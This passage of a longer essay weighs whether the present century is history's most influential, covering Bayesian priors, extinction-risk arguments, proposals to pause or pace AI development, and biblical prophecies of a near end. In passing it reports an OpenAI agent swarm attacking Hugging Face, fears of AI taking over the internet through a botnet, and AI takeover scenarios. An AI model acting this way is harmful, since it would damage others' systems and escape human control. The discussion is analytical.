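William MacAskill shares Ord's concern for the distant future but thinks the present is very unlikely to be its turning point. By his definition, a time is more influential the more expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time. This is narrower than the claim that this century decides the future, because a century could settle everything while nobody alive could foresee or steer the outcome. He would call such a century pivotal but not influential. He chose this definition because he wants to know whether people who care about the long-run future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors.

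In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) supposes that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is this one is one in a million. That is the prior probability, the figure to start from before looking at any evidence about the present.

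Bayes' rule shows how much evidence someone would need to move from a probability of one in a million to 10%. Expressed as odds, these are 1 to 999,999 and 1 to 9. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The factor needed is therefore 999,999 ÷ 9, or about 110,000.

MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians call evidence with a factor of 100 "decisive". He argues that the case for a decisive century consists of informal arguments about future events, which outsiders have rarely examined closely, so it can't deserve tens of thousands of times the weight of a good trial.

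The comparison makes the requirement look slightly harder to meet than it is. Factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so eleven independent trials, each with a factor of 3, would be enough (3 to the power of 11 is about 177,000). But the arguments about AI are not independent. Many of them assume that superintelligence would be hard to control and that one system could gain a lasting advantage, so several would fail together if those assumptions were wrong.

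In the later chapter, MacAskill counts people rather than centuries. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a person's prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the galaxy's stars, that chance falls to one in a million trillion.

He gives the evidence some weight, accepting that rapid growth and life on a single planet make the present unusual. In 2019 he put his own credence at between 0.1% and 1%, at least a thousand times the one-in-a-million prior, though he called that range made-up and unstable.

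### Whether early centuries deserve a higher prior

Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post, disputing the premise that every century is equally likely to be the decisive one. Extinction and value lock-in can each happen only once. Suppose the chance of such an event is 1% in every century that begins without one. The first century then has a 1% chance of being decisive, but the hundredth has only a 0.37% chance, because the event may already have happened.

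Nobody knows the rate, so Ord uses a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has not happened in n periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers a variant that halves this. He also thinks it makes more sense to count human lives than years, since about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Counting lives this way raises the prior probability to 5%, or 2.5% with his variant.

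Karnofsky also rejects equal chances, but he doesn't use Laplace's rule. He thinks it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable galactic civilisation within 100,000 years, or at least to give it a 10% chance of doing so within 10,000. Either assumption gives an average century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. He concedes that his own estimates for this century are still about a hundred times higher, so he needs further evidence specific to it.

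The choice of prior makes a very large difference to the evidence needed.

| Assumption | Prior for this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A million centuries with equal chances | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 110,000 |
| Ord's use of Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | About 220 |
| Karnofsky's estimate for a galactic launch | 1 in 1,000 | About 110 |
| Ord's use of Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | About 2 |

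MacAskill has several objections to Laplace's rule. Using it, the first human would have assigned a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even while expecting billions of successors. The answer also depends on whether one starts counting at the origin of mammals, humans or computers. The chances also may not add up to one. If there will only ever be three people, the rule gives a total chance of three-quarters that one of them is the most influential, although one of them must be.

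Ord agrees that the rule doesn't suit every superlative, and would use it only when the length of the series is unknown or when an early event rules out later ones, as extinction does. This answers the example of the strongest person well. But the rule gives the chance that a pivotal event happens, and people could live through such an event without being able to influence it. Ord's figure also changes a hundredfold when he switches from centuries to lives, so his 5% is no more secure than the figure it replaces.

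Still, his reply succeeds against the strongest form of MacAskill's objection. A person who isn't sure which prior is right should give some weight to each. Even a 10% weight on Ord's prior of 5% makes the combined prior at least 0.5%, and a Bayes factor of about 22 is enough to raise that to 10%. In the chapter, MacAskill accepts that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he wants to treat the reasons for this as evidence rather than build them into the prior.

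Other contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, where MacAskill published the post, also argued that the claim is not unlikely. One reasoned that new kinds of events must be more common early in history, because civilisation will eventually run out of new things to do, and that the decisive event will probably be the first of its kind. Another applied the principle of equal chances to the past, where it would have given absurdly low odds that humanity's first million years would include both farming and a journey to the Moon. A third distinguished a first from a maximum, with the example that the first year in which someone is named Steve will probably come early, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time.

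These arguments make an early hinge more plausible, but "early" may cover thousands of years. One commenter averaged over several simple patterns and estimated a more than 50% chance that the most influential moment had already passed, and a 2% chance that it would fall in the next ten centuries. The 2% works out to an average of 0.2% per century, which is thousands of times higher than if every century in a very long future were equally likely, but still far below Karnofsky's estimate.

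### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) attacks a different premise. He observes that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive for a very long time and have an astronomical number of descendants. Parfit and Ord, by contrast, call the present important because humanity might not survive it. If people knew that MacAskill's version was true, they would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

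Removing the assumption changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain, counting this one. The chance that this century is the most influential one remaining is 100% in the first case and one in a million in the second, so the weighted average is just over 10%. Dividing one by the expected number of centuries, about 900,000, gives a far lower and incorrect answer. Mogensen makes the same correction for people. With a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the prior is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

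The mathematics is right, but almost all of that 10% comes from the case in which there are no later centuries to compare with this one. If humanity goes on to have an enormous future, the prior is still one in a million. MacAskill clarified in a correction to his 2019 post that he means this second case. People who believe that humanity will be safe if it gets through this century are committed to the claim in that case too, because they expect a long future that the present made possible.

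Mogensen limits the use of the objection to the full decisiveness claim without refuting it. We cannot infer from the vast number of possible future centuries that extinction in this one is extremely unlikely, because the number of future centuries depends on whether humanity survives. In the forum discussion, Ord similarly objects that MacAskill's method would imply almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in during the next century, even after considering the evidence. He finds that result suspicious in itself.

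MacAskill also has an argument that does not depend on priors. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing of how long humanity might last. That person would have done better to pass money on to the present than to try to improve the distant future directly. Later people will probably know much more than people today do, so they should be more influential still.

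Mogensen replies that the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as an investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. And if the returns from both had always risen together, the rise would be no reason to wait. If AI causes values to become fixed this century, later people may know more but have nothing left to decide. The argument from growing knowledge therefore works only if later people can still change the future, which Karnofsky denies in his last premise.

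### Suspicion of people who think their own time is special

Besides the low prior, MacAskill has a second reason for doubt, which he calls fishiness. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but people become suspicious only when the cards come out in perfect order, because a failure to shuffle them would explain it. Similarly, when people conclude that they live at the most important time ever, a mistake in their reasoning may be a better explanation than the truth of the conclusion.

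He gives reasons to expect such mistakes. People notice present events more easily than those in the distant past or future. He says that people who want the world to do more about extinction, himself included, also have a motive to overstate the danger. His example is Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later. Religious believers in many periods have also thought they were the last generation.

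This suspicion is separate from the argument about priors, which concerns how likely the claim is before anyone looks at the evidence. It is about how often apparently good evidence turns up when the claim is false. Someone can reject giving every century an equal chance of being decisive, as Ord does, and still distrust people's judgement of their own time.

The 2019 post includes a rough estimate of the effect. MacAskill supposes that people at a real hinge would certainly see evidence of it, and that people in one ordinary century out of a hundred would see equally strong evidence. That gives a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 0.1% and Karnofsky's prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 9%. MacAskill thinks one century in a hundred is a generous assumption, and lists the founding of the great religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars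 among the times that might have seemed decisive. If ten centuries in a hundred would have seemed decisive, the Bayes factor falls to 10 and Karnofsky's prior rises to only about 1%.

However, the suspicion can at most cancel the evidence. If people in every century were equally convinced that their own was special, their conviction would have a Bayes factor of 1 and would leave the prior unchanged. It would count against the claim only if people at real turning points were less likely than others to believe they were at one, and there is no obvious reason to think they are.

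The evidence behind the false alarms also matters. Li Si relied on his king's military advantage over his rivals. Karnofsky relies partly on growth rates that nobody could have observed before the nineteenth century, and partly on machines that do research. The relevant comparison is with past centuries that had evidence of that quality, which are probably fewer than those in which people felt important. The suspicion applies more strongly to the less testable parts of his argument, especially the stability of a civilisation that doesn't yet exist.

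Karnofsky's own answer to the long record of such beliefs is that many of them could be true. On Cold Takes, he imagines bacteria claiming to live in the most important five-billion-year period, early animals claiming the most important eon, and people in the Scientific Revolution claiming the most important millennium. Because change keeps speeding up, each could be right, with each period shorter than the one before and contained within it. But the pattern also suggests that a still more important period usually follows, so it favours the present only if the series ends soon. In Karnofsky's argument, that again depends on values becoming fixed.

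### Thorstad's objection and the time after AI

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that if the present danger is high, preventing extinction can be less valuable for the long-run future, unless the danger later falls. He doesn't dispute that the present is dangerous. He raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and his paper *High risk, low reward* gives the proofs.

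In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If r is 20%, people who survive this century can expect a future worth 5v (v/r), counting the century they have survived. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching that future, a gain of 0.1v. If the risk is 2% in every century, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 points, but the future is now worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. The benefit is a tenth of the value of one century, however long the future might have been.

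The benefit is much larger if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates the value of the same cut, from 20% to 18%, for dangerous periods of different lengths and different levels of risk afterward. The figures are in centuries' worth of value.

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
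| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

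Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad answers that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so if one of them began to act for all humanity, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, but risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. But the dangers that worry Ord come mainly from technology, and safety technology can add to them. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it.

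Thorstad discusses AI as a source of danger but sets aside the argument that it could end the dangerous period, explaining in a footnote that answering it would take too much space. He is referring to Bostrom's proposal that AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This would meet both of Thorstad's conditions. If it happened within this century and left a risk of 0.1% per century, his formula would make the cut worth about 20 centuries. There is also reason to think the risk of AI takeover in particular would fall. A superintelligence that served human interests and had a secure lead could prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, whereas a country that avoids nuclear war this year faces the same danger next year.

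But solving alignment once would not be enough. If several companies and governments had superintelligent systems, they could use them to develop new weapons, and each new generation of AI could bring another risk of losing control. A risk of 0.1% per century is about one in 100,000 per year, and no institution has a record long enough to show that it can keep humanity that safe. A single authority would also have to last, and if it were tyrannical, its lasting would be a different catastrophe. The safe period is most plausible if one system or group can decide the future, so Bostrom's proposal relies on much the same premise as Karnofsky's argument and adds little independent support.

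AI is therefore a reason to take the possibility of a safe period seriously, but not to expect one. Some people would consider that enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after two dangerous centuries, and a 90% chance that it never falls. The cut is then worth about 16 centuries on average, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. Thorstad warns in a related context against letting small probabilities of enormous gains dominate a decision. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky similarly doubted that a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century would be enough to support the conclusions he and his colleagues had drawn from it.

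About eight billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance that AI kills everyone from 20% to 18% would save 160 million lives on average. Preventing extinction would therefore be worth a great deal even if it didn't matter for billions of years and this century were no more decisive than any other.

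## How "soon" becomes "act now"

Those 160 million lives are a reason to act, but neither they nor a near date shows that anyone has to act this year. The argument from "soon" to "now" needs three more premises. First, the outcome must be irreversible, because if people could repair the mistake, they could wait and see. Second, some action must be able to change the outcome. Third, that action must take time to prepare, because otherwise people could wait until just before the outcome to act.

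### What a year of delay costs

In a hypothetical example, researchers need three years to learn how to control superintelligence. Superintelligence has a 15% chance of arriving in each of the next four years and a 40% chance of arriving later.

If the researchers start now, they finish at the end of year 3. They are too late if superintelligence arrives before then, which leaves a 55% chance of finishing in time. If they start a year from now, they finish at the end of year 4, and that chance falls by 15 percentage points to 40%.

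Those 15 points are the chance that superintelligence arrives in year 4, not in year 1. If it arrives while the researchers are still waiting, starting immediately would not have helped, because they would still have been at least two years from finishing. The delay matters only if superintelligence arrives after they would have finished with an immediate start and before they finish with a late one. In general, if the work takes L years, putting it off for d years raises the chance that superintelligence arrives first by F(L + d) − F(L), where F(t) is the chance that it has arrived by time t.

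A shorter timeline can therefore make a long project less urgent. Suppose the chances for the four years are 40%, 30%, 15% and 5%, leaving 10% for later. The table shows the chance of finishing in time on both timelines, for the research and for a measure that takes one year to arrange, such as an agreement to pause.

| | 15% in each of years 1–4 | 40%, 30%, 15%, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year project, started now | 55% | 15% |
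| Three-year project, started in a year | 40% | 10% |
| One-year measure, started now | 85% | 60% |
| One-year measure, started in a year | 70% | 30% |

On the shorter timeline, putting off the research lowers its chance of being in time by only 5 percentage points, but putting off the one-year measure lowers its chance by 30. If a pause took effect immediately and delayed superintelligence by two years, the three-year project would be in time in 85% of cases on the first timeline and 60% on the second. People who expect superintelligence very soon therefore have good reason to prefer a pause to long research projects, and anyone who still wants the research to matter needs the pause too.

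Waiting can also help, because people may learn something in the meantime. On the first timeline, a late start is better if the extra year makes the finished work more than 1.375 times as likely to succeed (0.55 ÷ 0.40). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reasons similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent. Studying them to understand those dangers, he argues, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models far more informative.

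That is a fair point about research on models, but it is weaker for laws, inspections and international agreements, because people could have begun preparing those without a dangerous model to study.

### The calls to pause or slow down

Lifland and his co-authors write that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or greatly slow the development of the most advanced AI. They would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They cite the danger of misalignment and also argue that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself.

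Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the pause should come first because it would give more time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

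Christiano is worried about an earlier deadline, after which companies could not slow down even if they wanted to. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano says that slowing down during an intelligence explosion would be "very costly and painful". A company might build a dangerous system and decide not to release it, but someone could steal the system or the techniques behind it. The company would then have a rival with the same technology, so its own restraint would no longer keep anyone safe. Christiano also doubts that companies would notice in time that something was going wrong.

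Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's remedy as companies pausing algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights. Algorithmic progress means better methods, as opposed to more hardware, and weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. 80,000 Hours, which republished Christiano's lectures, describes this as slowing down now so that they can brake later, when it counts.

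This argument requires only that good security might take longer to build than superintelligence. It doesn't require confidence that superintelligence is a year away, although Christiano gives that a one-in-three chance if nobody slows down. But it doesn't cover what companies should do if good security is out of reach, in which case a pause until every model is safe from theft might never end. Mowshowitz thinks it seems impossible to protect a model from a foreign state while it runs on a large share of the world's AI chips, though he sees some chance of protecting a model that stays inside the company.

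Amodei asks for less than either of them. He wants companies to "pace" AI, meaning to slow the growth of its capabilities without halting it. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, and he was alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This warning of imminent harm is about economic disaster rather than extinction. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to work on alignment.

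*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a more specific measure. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Lifland welcomes the idea but estimates that it would delay AI only slightly. If every improvement from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would cause a delay of only two or three days. These are medians of very wide ranges, but none is close to the year or two that Amodei asked for in September.

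Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) is much harsher. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when only stopping is safe. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

Much of this dispute is about how long alignment work will take. If one or two years would be enough, American companies might be able to slow down on their own and still stay ahead of China. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he sees little hope without an international agreement. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

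Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and the panel on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed how an eighteen-month pause would affect cancer cures. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so delaying a complete cure by eighteen months would lead to about 15 million deaths. Lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.2 percentage points would save about 16 million lives on average. A pause that lowered the risk by even that much would therefore save more lives than the delay lost, but a pause that didn't lower the risk would cause those deaths without any benefit.

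In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, separate preparing for a slowdown from starting one. They are unsure how great the danger is and warn against slowing AI lightly. But they want the US government to begin "low-regret" measures now so that it could slow AI later if necessary. These measures would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Someone can accept this urgency claim without wanting a pause today.

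### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman rejects the premise of irreversibility. In a debate that Liron Shapira hosted and published as *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Korman says he expects AI to cause failures well short of extinction. People would learn from them, fight back and stop dangerous projects if they had to. Shapira objects that he sees nobody at the AI companies with a button that would stop everything. Korman answers that if a company could no longer stop its own system, the president could order a drone strike on it.

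Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, also expect a warning. Their example is a power cut that affects 93 million people for a month and kills two million. They think such a disaster could lead the American and Chinese presidents to agree on a halt. But in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they told Shapira that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist yet.

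Even if Korman is right about the warning, people could be unable to act on it. A disaster may persuade governments to act, but they will need inspection methods, secure data centres and legal powers, all of which take time to put in place. If a warning is likely, there is less reason to stop AI development today and more reason to build the means of stopping it.

Some people think there is another reason to delay a pause, which is that an early one might collapse for lack of support and make a second harder to win. In November, Daniel Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The subtitle of *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a remark from their conversation that after a pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". In the illustration, avoiding a failed early pause is a benefit of waiting, and it has to outweigh the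 points lost by waiting.

### Racing and resignation

Some people who agree that superintelligence is near have also concluded that their country should build it as fast as possible. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He considered artificial general intelligence plausible by 2027 and expected superintelligence to follow soon after. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to reach it before China. He also thought a comfortable lead would let American developers slow down at the critical moment to work on safety.

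Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security at AI companies, as Christiano does now. But the irreversible outcome Aschenbrenner stressed was defeat by a dictatorship, and that danger makes a pause look like the reckless choice.

In 2026, people who wanted a slowdown still had to answer this argument, and some partly accepted it. In an essay reported by Semafor, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. When Amodei called for pacing in September, President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times described the same proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Each side could treat a call to slow down as a move in the race.

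Companies have a similar problem. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back a model for a week gives its rivals a week to win over its customers, investors and researchers. The companies may all believe a slowdown would be safer, but none wants to slow down first.

Racing to build a superintelligence makes sense only if the winner can control it. The argument for racing also assumes that the leader can keep its secrets. If China can steal the system, American companies that race ahead are also doing research for China. Christiano's worry about theft therefore counts against racing as well as against waiting, at least until security improves.

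Others have concluded that it is already too late. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post known as *Death with Dignity*, arguing that humanity was very unlikely to survive and should at least try to die with dignity. The date made some readers wonder whether he was joking. He was still telling people to keep working, though without expecting to succeed. He measured dignity by how much people improved humanity's odds of survival, so doubling very poor odds counted as real progress. A year later, in *Time* magazine, he called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development.

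Some readers may take only the despair from such writing. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Shapira's links for his guest, the AI safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, include a 2025 post with a title criticizing people for telling others that everything is hopeless.

The illustration partly supports despair. If superintelligence were certain to arrive within three years, the three-year project would fail whenever it started, so delaying it would do no harm. But the one-year measure could still succeed. To conclude that nothing is worth doing, a person must also believe that every faster measure would fail, which a near date alone doesn't show.

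### Emergency powers and public debate

Whether or not a warning is true, it can change how a government makes decisions. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the best-known theory of how this happens, called securitisation. A speaker presents something as a threat to survival and claims that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. If the audience accepts this, the government can use powers that people would normally refuse it, such as secrecy or rule by decree. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues within ordinary politics, where people can argue about them and change their minds.

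An extinction warning with an urgency claim fits this description closely. Other threats to survival usually concern one country or group, whose interests people can weigh against those of others. When everyone is threatened, almost any restriction can seem small by comparison.

Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev make a related criticism in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which analyses one text each from people who warn of extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and people who focus on its present harms. They conclude that all three camps treat the course of AI as largely fixed, and so narrow the range of policies that seem possible. In their view, prominent writers on extinction risk favour government by experts over wider democratic debate. With only three texts, the study can show how such arguments work, but not whether they have changed any law.

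A case from June 2026 shows how urgency about extinction can lead someone to accept a bad process for the sake of the result. After the US government used export controls to ban Anthropic's model Claude Fable, Shapira said that officials had handled the ban "like a clown show" and from bad motives. He still welcomed it in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, because he said it proved that a government could stop an AI system. Prakash Narayanan, who was also on the programme, agreed that the ban set a precedent but called it something of "a small tyranny". By Shapira's own account, the government had poor reasons for the ban, so this is not a case of extinction warnings producing emergency powers.

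In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to securitise advanced AI whatever anyone says about extinction, because the systems can already carry out serious cyberattacks. He notes that American officials are considering limits on open-source models and giving intelligence agencies more control over AI policy. He accepts that the dangers are real but fears that the new powers will be hard to take back, so he looks for security measures that spread some of the power instead of concentrating all of it.

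People who want to act quickly can reply that delay is also a choice. While legislators debate, a few companies keep deciding how fast AI advances, and voters have no more say in that than they would in an emergency decree. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. A slowdown would also give the public more time to debate, as Amodei argues in his September essay. Racing leaves less time for debate and gives governments a reason for secrecy, so the securitisation objection is at least as strong against racing as against a pause.

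But the reply doesn't justify every shortcut. Because laws take time, Amodei also wants AI companies to agree on safety standards among themselves while legislators work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. That may be quicker, but it means the companies write the first version of their own rules. A government that must act before it has finished debating can still publish its reasons, let courts review its decisions and set an expiry date for its powers. Few of the dangers that speakers describe are so close that these safeguards would use up the remaining time.

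People can choose a policy without settling when superintelligence will arrive. Mowshowitz advises rejecting any plan that needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, and any plan that assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Kokotajlo and Erdil have different forecasts but agreed that the world needed a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it might need a treaty later. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this about a 20% chance, and his median for full automation is 2040.

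By Mowshowitz's standard, a three-year research project is not enough on its own, because it would come too late if superintelligence arrived in 2027. A one-year pause without research is not enough either, because developers would end the pause knowing no more about how to control superintelligence.

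## How religious prophecy speaks of a near end

More than 2,500 years ago, prophets were telling people to act before a catastrophe whose date nobody knew. Critics of AI extinction warnings often point out the resemblance, usually as a reason not to take the warnings seriously. But the prophets said the event was near in several ways, and some later religious writers had to explain why it was late.

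### Nearness without a date

Amos, who preached in the northern kingdom of Israel in the eighth century BC, made the earliest known mention of the "day of the LORD". According to a note on *Amos* in the online Bible of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), this was a specific time, known only to God, when he would defeat his enemies. Amos's listeners looked forward to it because they assumed that God's enemies were their own. He told them that their injustice had made them God's enemies too, so the day would bring them darkness. He compared it to escaping from a lion only to meet a bear, but didn't say how soon it would come.

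About a century later, Zephaniah told the people of Judah that the day was "near and very swiftly coming" (USCCB's *Zephaniah*), but he gave no date. He prophesied under King Josiah, who reigned from about 640 to 609 BC, and the Babylonians destroyed Jerusalem in about 587. If that was the day he meant, it came between 22 and 53 years after he spoke. But he also announced a sudden end for everyone on earth, which did not happen, though the Hebrew word for "earth" can also mean "land". He criticized people who expected God to do nothing, good or bad, and compared them to the dregs at the bottom of a wine jar.

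The prophet Joel took a disaster his listeners could see as a sign that the day of the LORD was near. Locusts and drought had ruined the harvest, and most people thought it was just another bad year for farmers. USCCB's *Joel* explains that the prophet expected his audience to recognize what the disaster meant. In the next chapter, God tells the people that they can return to him "even now", and Joel adds that God may relent. In the USCCB's reading, the people fast and pray, and God withholds the punishment. Joel therefore makes an urgency claim as well as an imminence claim.

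In USCCB's *Jonah*, Jonah enters the Assyrian city of Nineveh and announces that it will be overthrown in forty days (three in the ancient Greek translation). The whole city fasts, the king orders even the animals to wear sackcloth, and God does not carry out the threat. Jonah's announcement included no condition, but the king acted as if it did, reasoning that God might change his mind.

Jonah's prophecy is the clearest example of a countdown to destruction, though other prophets also named a period. Jeremiah said that Babylon would dominate the region for seventy years, and his rival Hananiah promised that God would break its power within two, but both were predicting when foreign rule would end.

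A prophecy that sets a deadline can be proved wrong when the date passes, unlike one that says only that the end is near. Deuteronomy 18 says that if something a prophet announces in God's name doesn't happen, God did not send the message. By that test alone, Jonah was a false prophet. The usual defence is that his warning was conditional, and Jeremiah 18 supports this with a general rule that God relents when a threatened nation reforms. But unstated conditions can excuse almost any failed prediction, so the defence needs separate evidence that people changed their behaviour and that the change prevented the disaster. The narrator of Jonah provides this evidence by reporting what God saw and decided, but real warnings have no such narrator.

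### Explaining why the end is late

Habakkuk, who prophesied around 600 BC, complained that God was letting injustice go unpunished. In USCCB's *Habakkuk*, God tells him to write down a vision of what is coming and to wait if it delays, because it "will not be late". In several of the translations collected in Bible Gateway's *Habakkuk 2:3*, the vision may only "seem slow", which removes the apparent contradiction because the vision is on time by God's expectations and late only by human ones. The USCCB's editors explain that writing the vision down would let people verify it once it came true. But waiting could never show that the vision was false, because it had no date.

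More than five centuries later, a Jewish sect used the same verse to explain why the end it expected was delayed. Its commentary on Habakkuk was among the first of the Dead Sea Scrolls, which were found at Qumran from 1947 onwards. The unnamed commentator applies the prophet's words, line by line, to the sect and its enemies. He writes that God told Habakkuk what would happen to the last generation but not when the period would end, and that God later revealed the prophets' mysteries to the sect's leader, the Teacher of Righteousness. He takes the verse about delay to mean that the final age will last longer than the prophets had said, because God's mysteries are wonderful. He praises the people who don't slacken during the delay.

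Another text connected with the sect, the Damascus Document, counts about forty years from the Teacher's death to the end of the people who had turned against him. Some scholars therefore think that members expected the end around a known time, and that the commentator wrote after that time had passed. If so, he gave up the date but still believed he was living in the final age.

The first Christians faced a similar problem within about twenty years of Jesus's death. Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, from about AD 50, is probably the oldest surviving Christian document. Some members of the church in Thessalonica had died, and the rest were afraid that the dead would miss Christ's return. In USCCB's *1 Thessalonians*, Paul reassures them and includes himself among "we who are alive, who are left until the coming of the Lord". A few verses later, he says they don't need him to write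 about when this will happen, because the day will come "like a thief in the night" (Biblia's *1 Thessalonians 4:15–5:4*).

Many scholars conclude that Paul expected to live to see Christ return. Catholic Answers' *St. Paul Isn't Talking About the Rapture* rejects this, suggesting that Paul's "we" in 1 Thessalonians either quotes the Thessalonians' own question or is Paul putting himself in their place, since he admits that nobody knows the time. The second suggestion is possible, but the reason given for it is weak, because a person who doesn't know the day can still expect it within thirty years. In later letters Paul does consider that he may die first.

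The second letter to the Thessalonians asks its readers not to be alarmed by claims that the day of the Lord is "at hand", in the wording of the Vatican's *New American Bible* (2002). Some translators prefer "has already come". The letter says two things must happen first, a mass abandonment of the faith and the appearance of a "lawless one" who claims to be God. Many scholars doubt that Paul wrote it, partly because these warning signs seem to conflict with the first letter, which says the day will come like a thief in the night. Others answer that Paul was correcting people who had taken his first letter too far.

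The best-known difficulty is in Mark 13, which most scholars date to around AD 70, when the Romans destroyed Jerusalem and its temple. Jesus predicts the temple's destruction, and four disciples ask him when it will happen and what sign will come first. He tells them to expect wars, earthquakes and famines, but calls these only the beginning of the labour pains. He then describes the sun going dark and the Son of Man coming in the clouds. He says that "this generation will not pass away" before all these things happen, and two verses later he says that nobody knows the day or hour, not even the Son.

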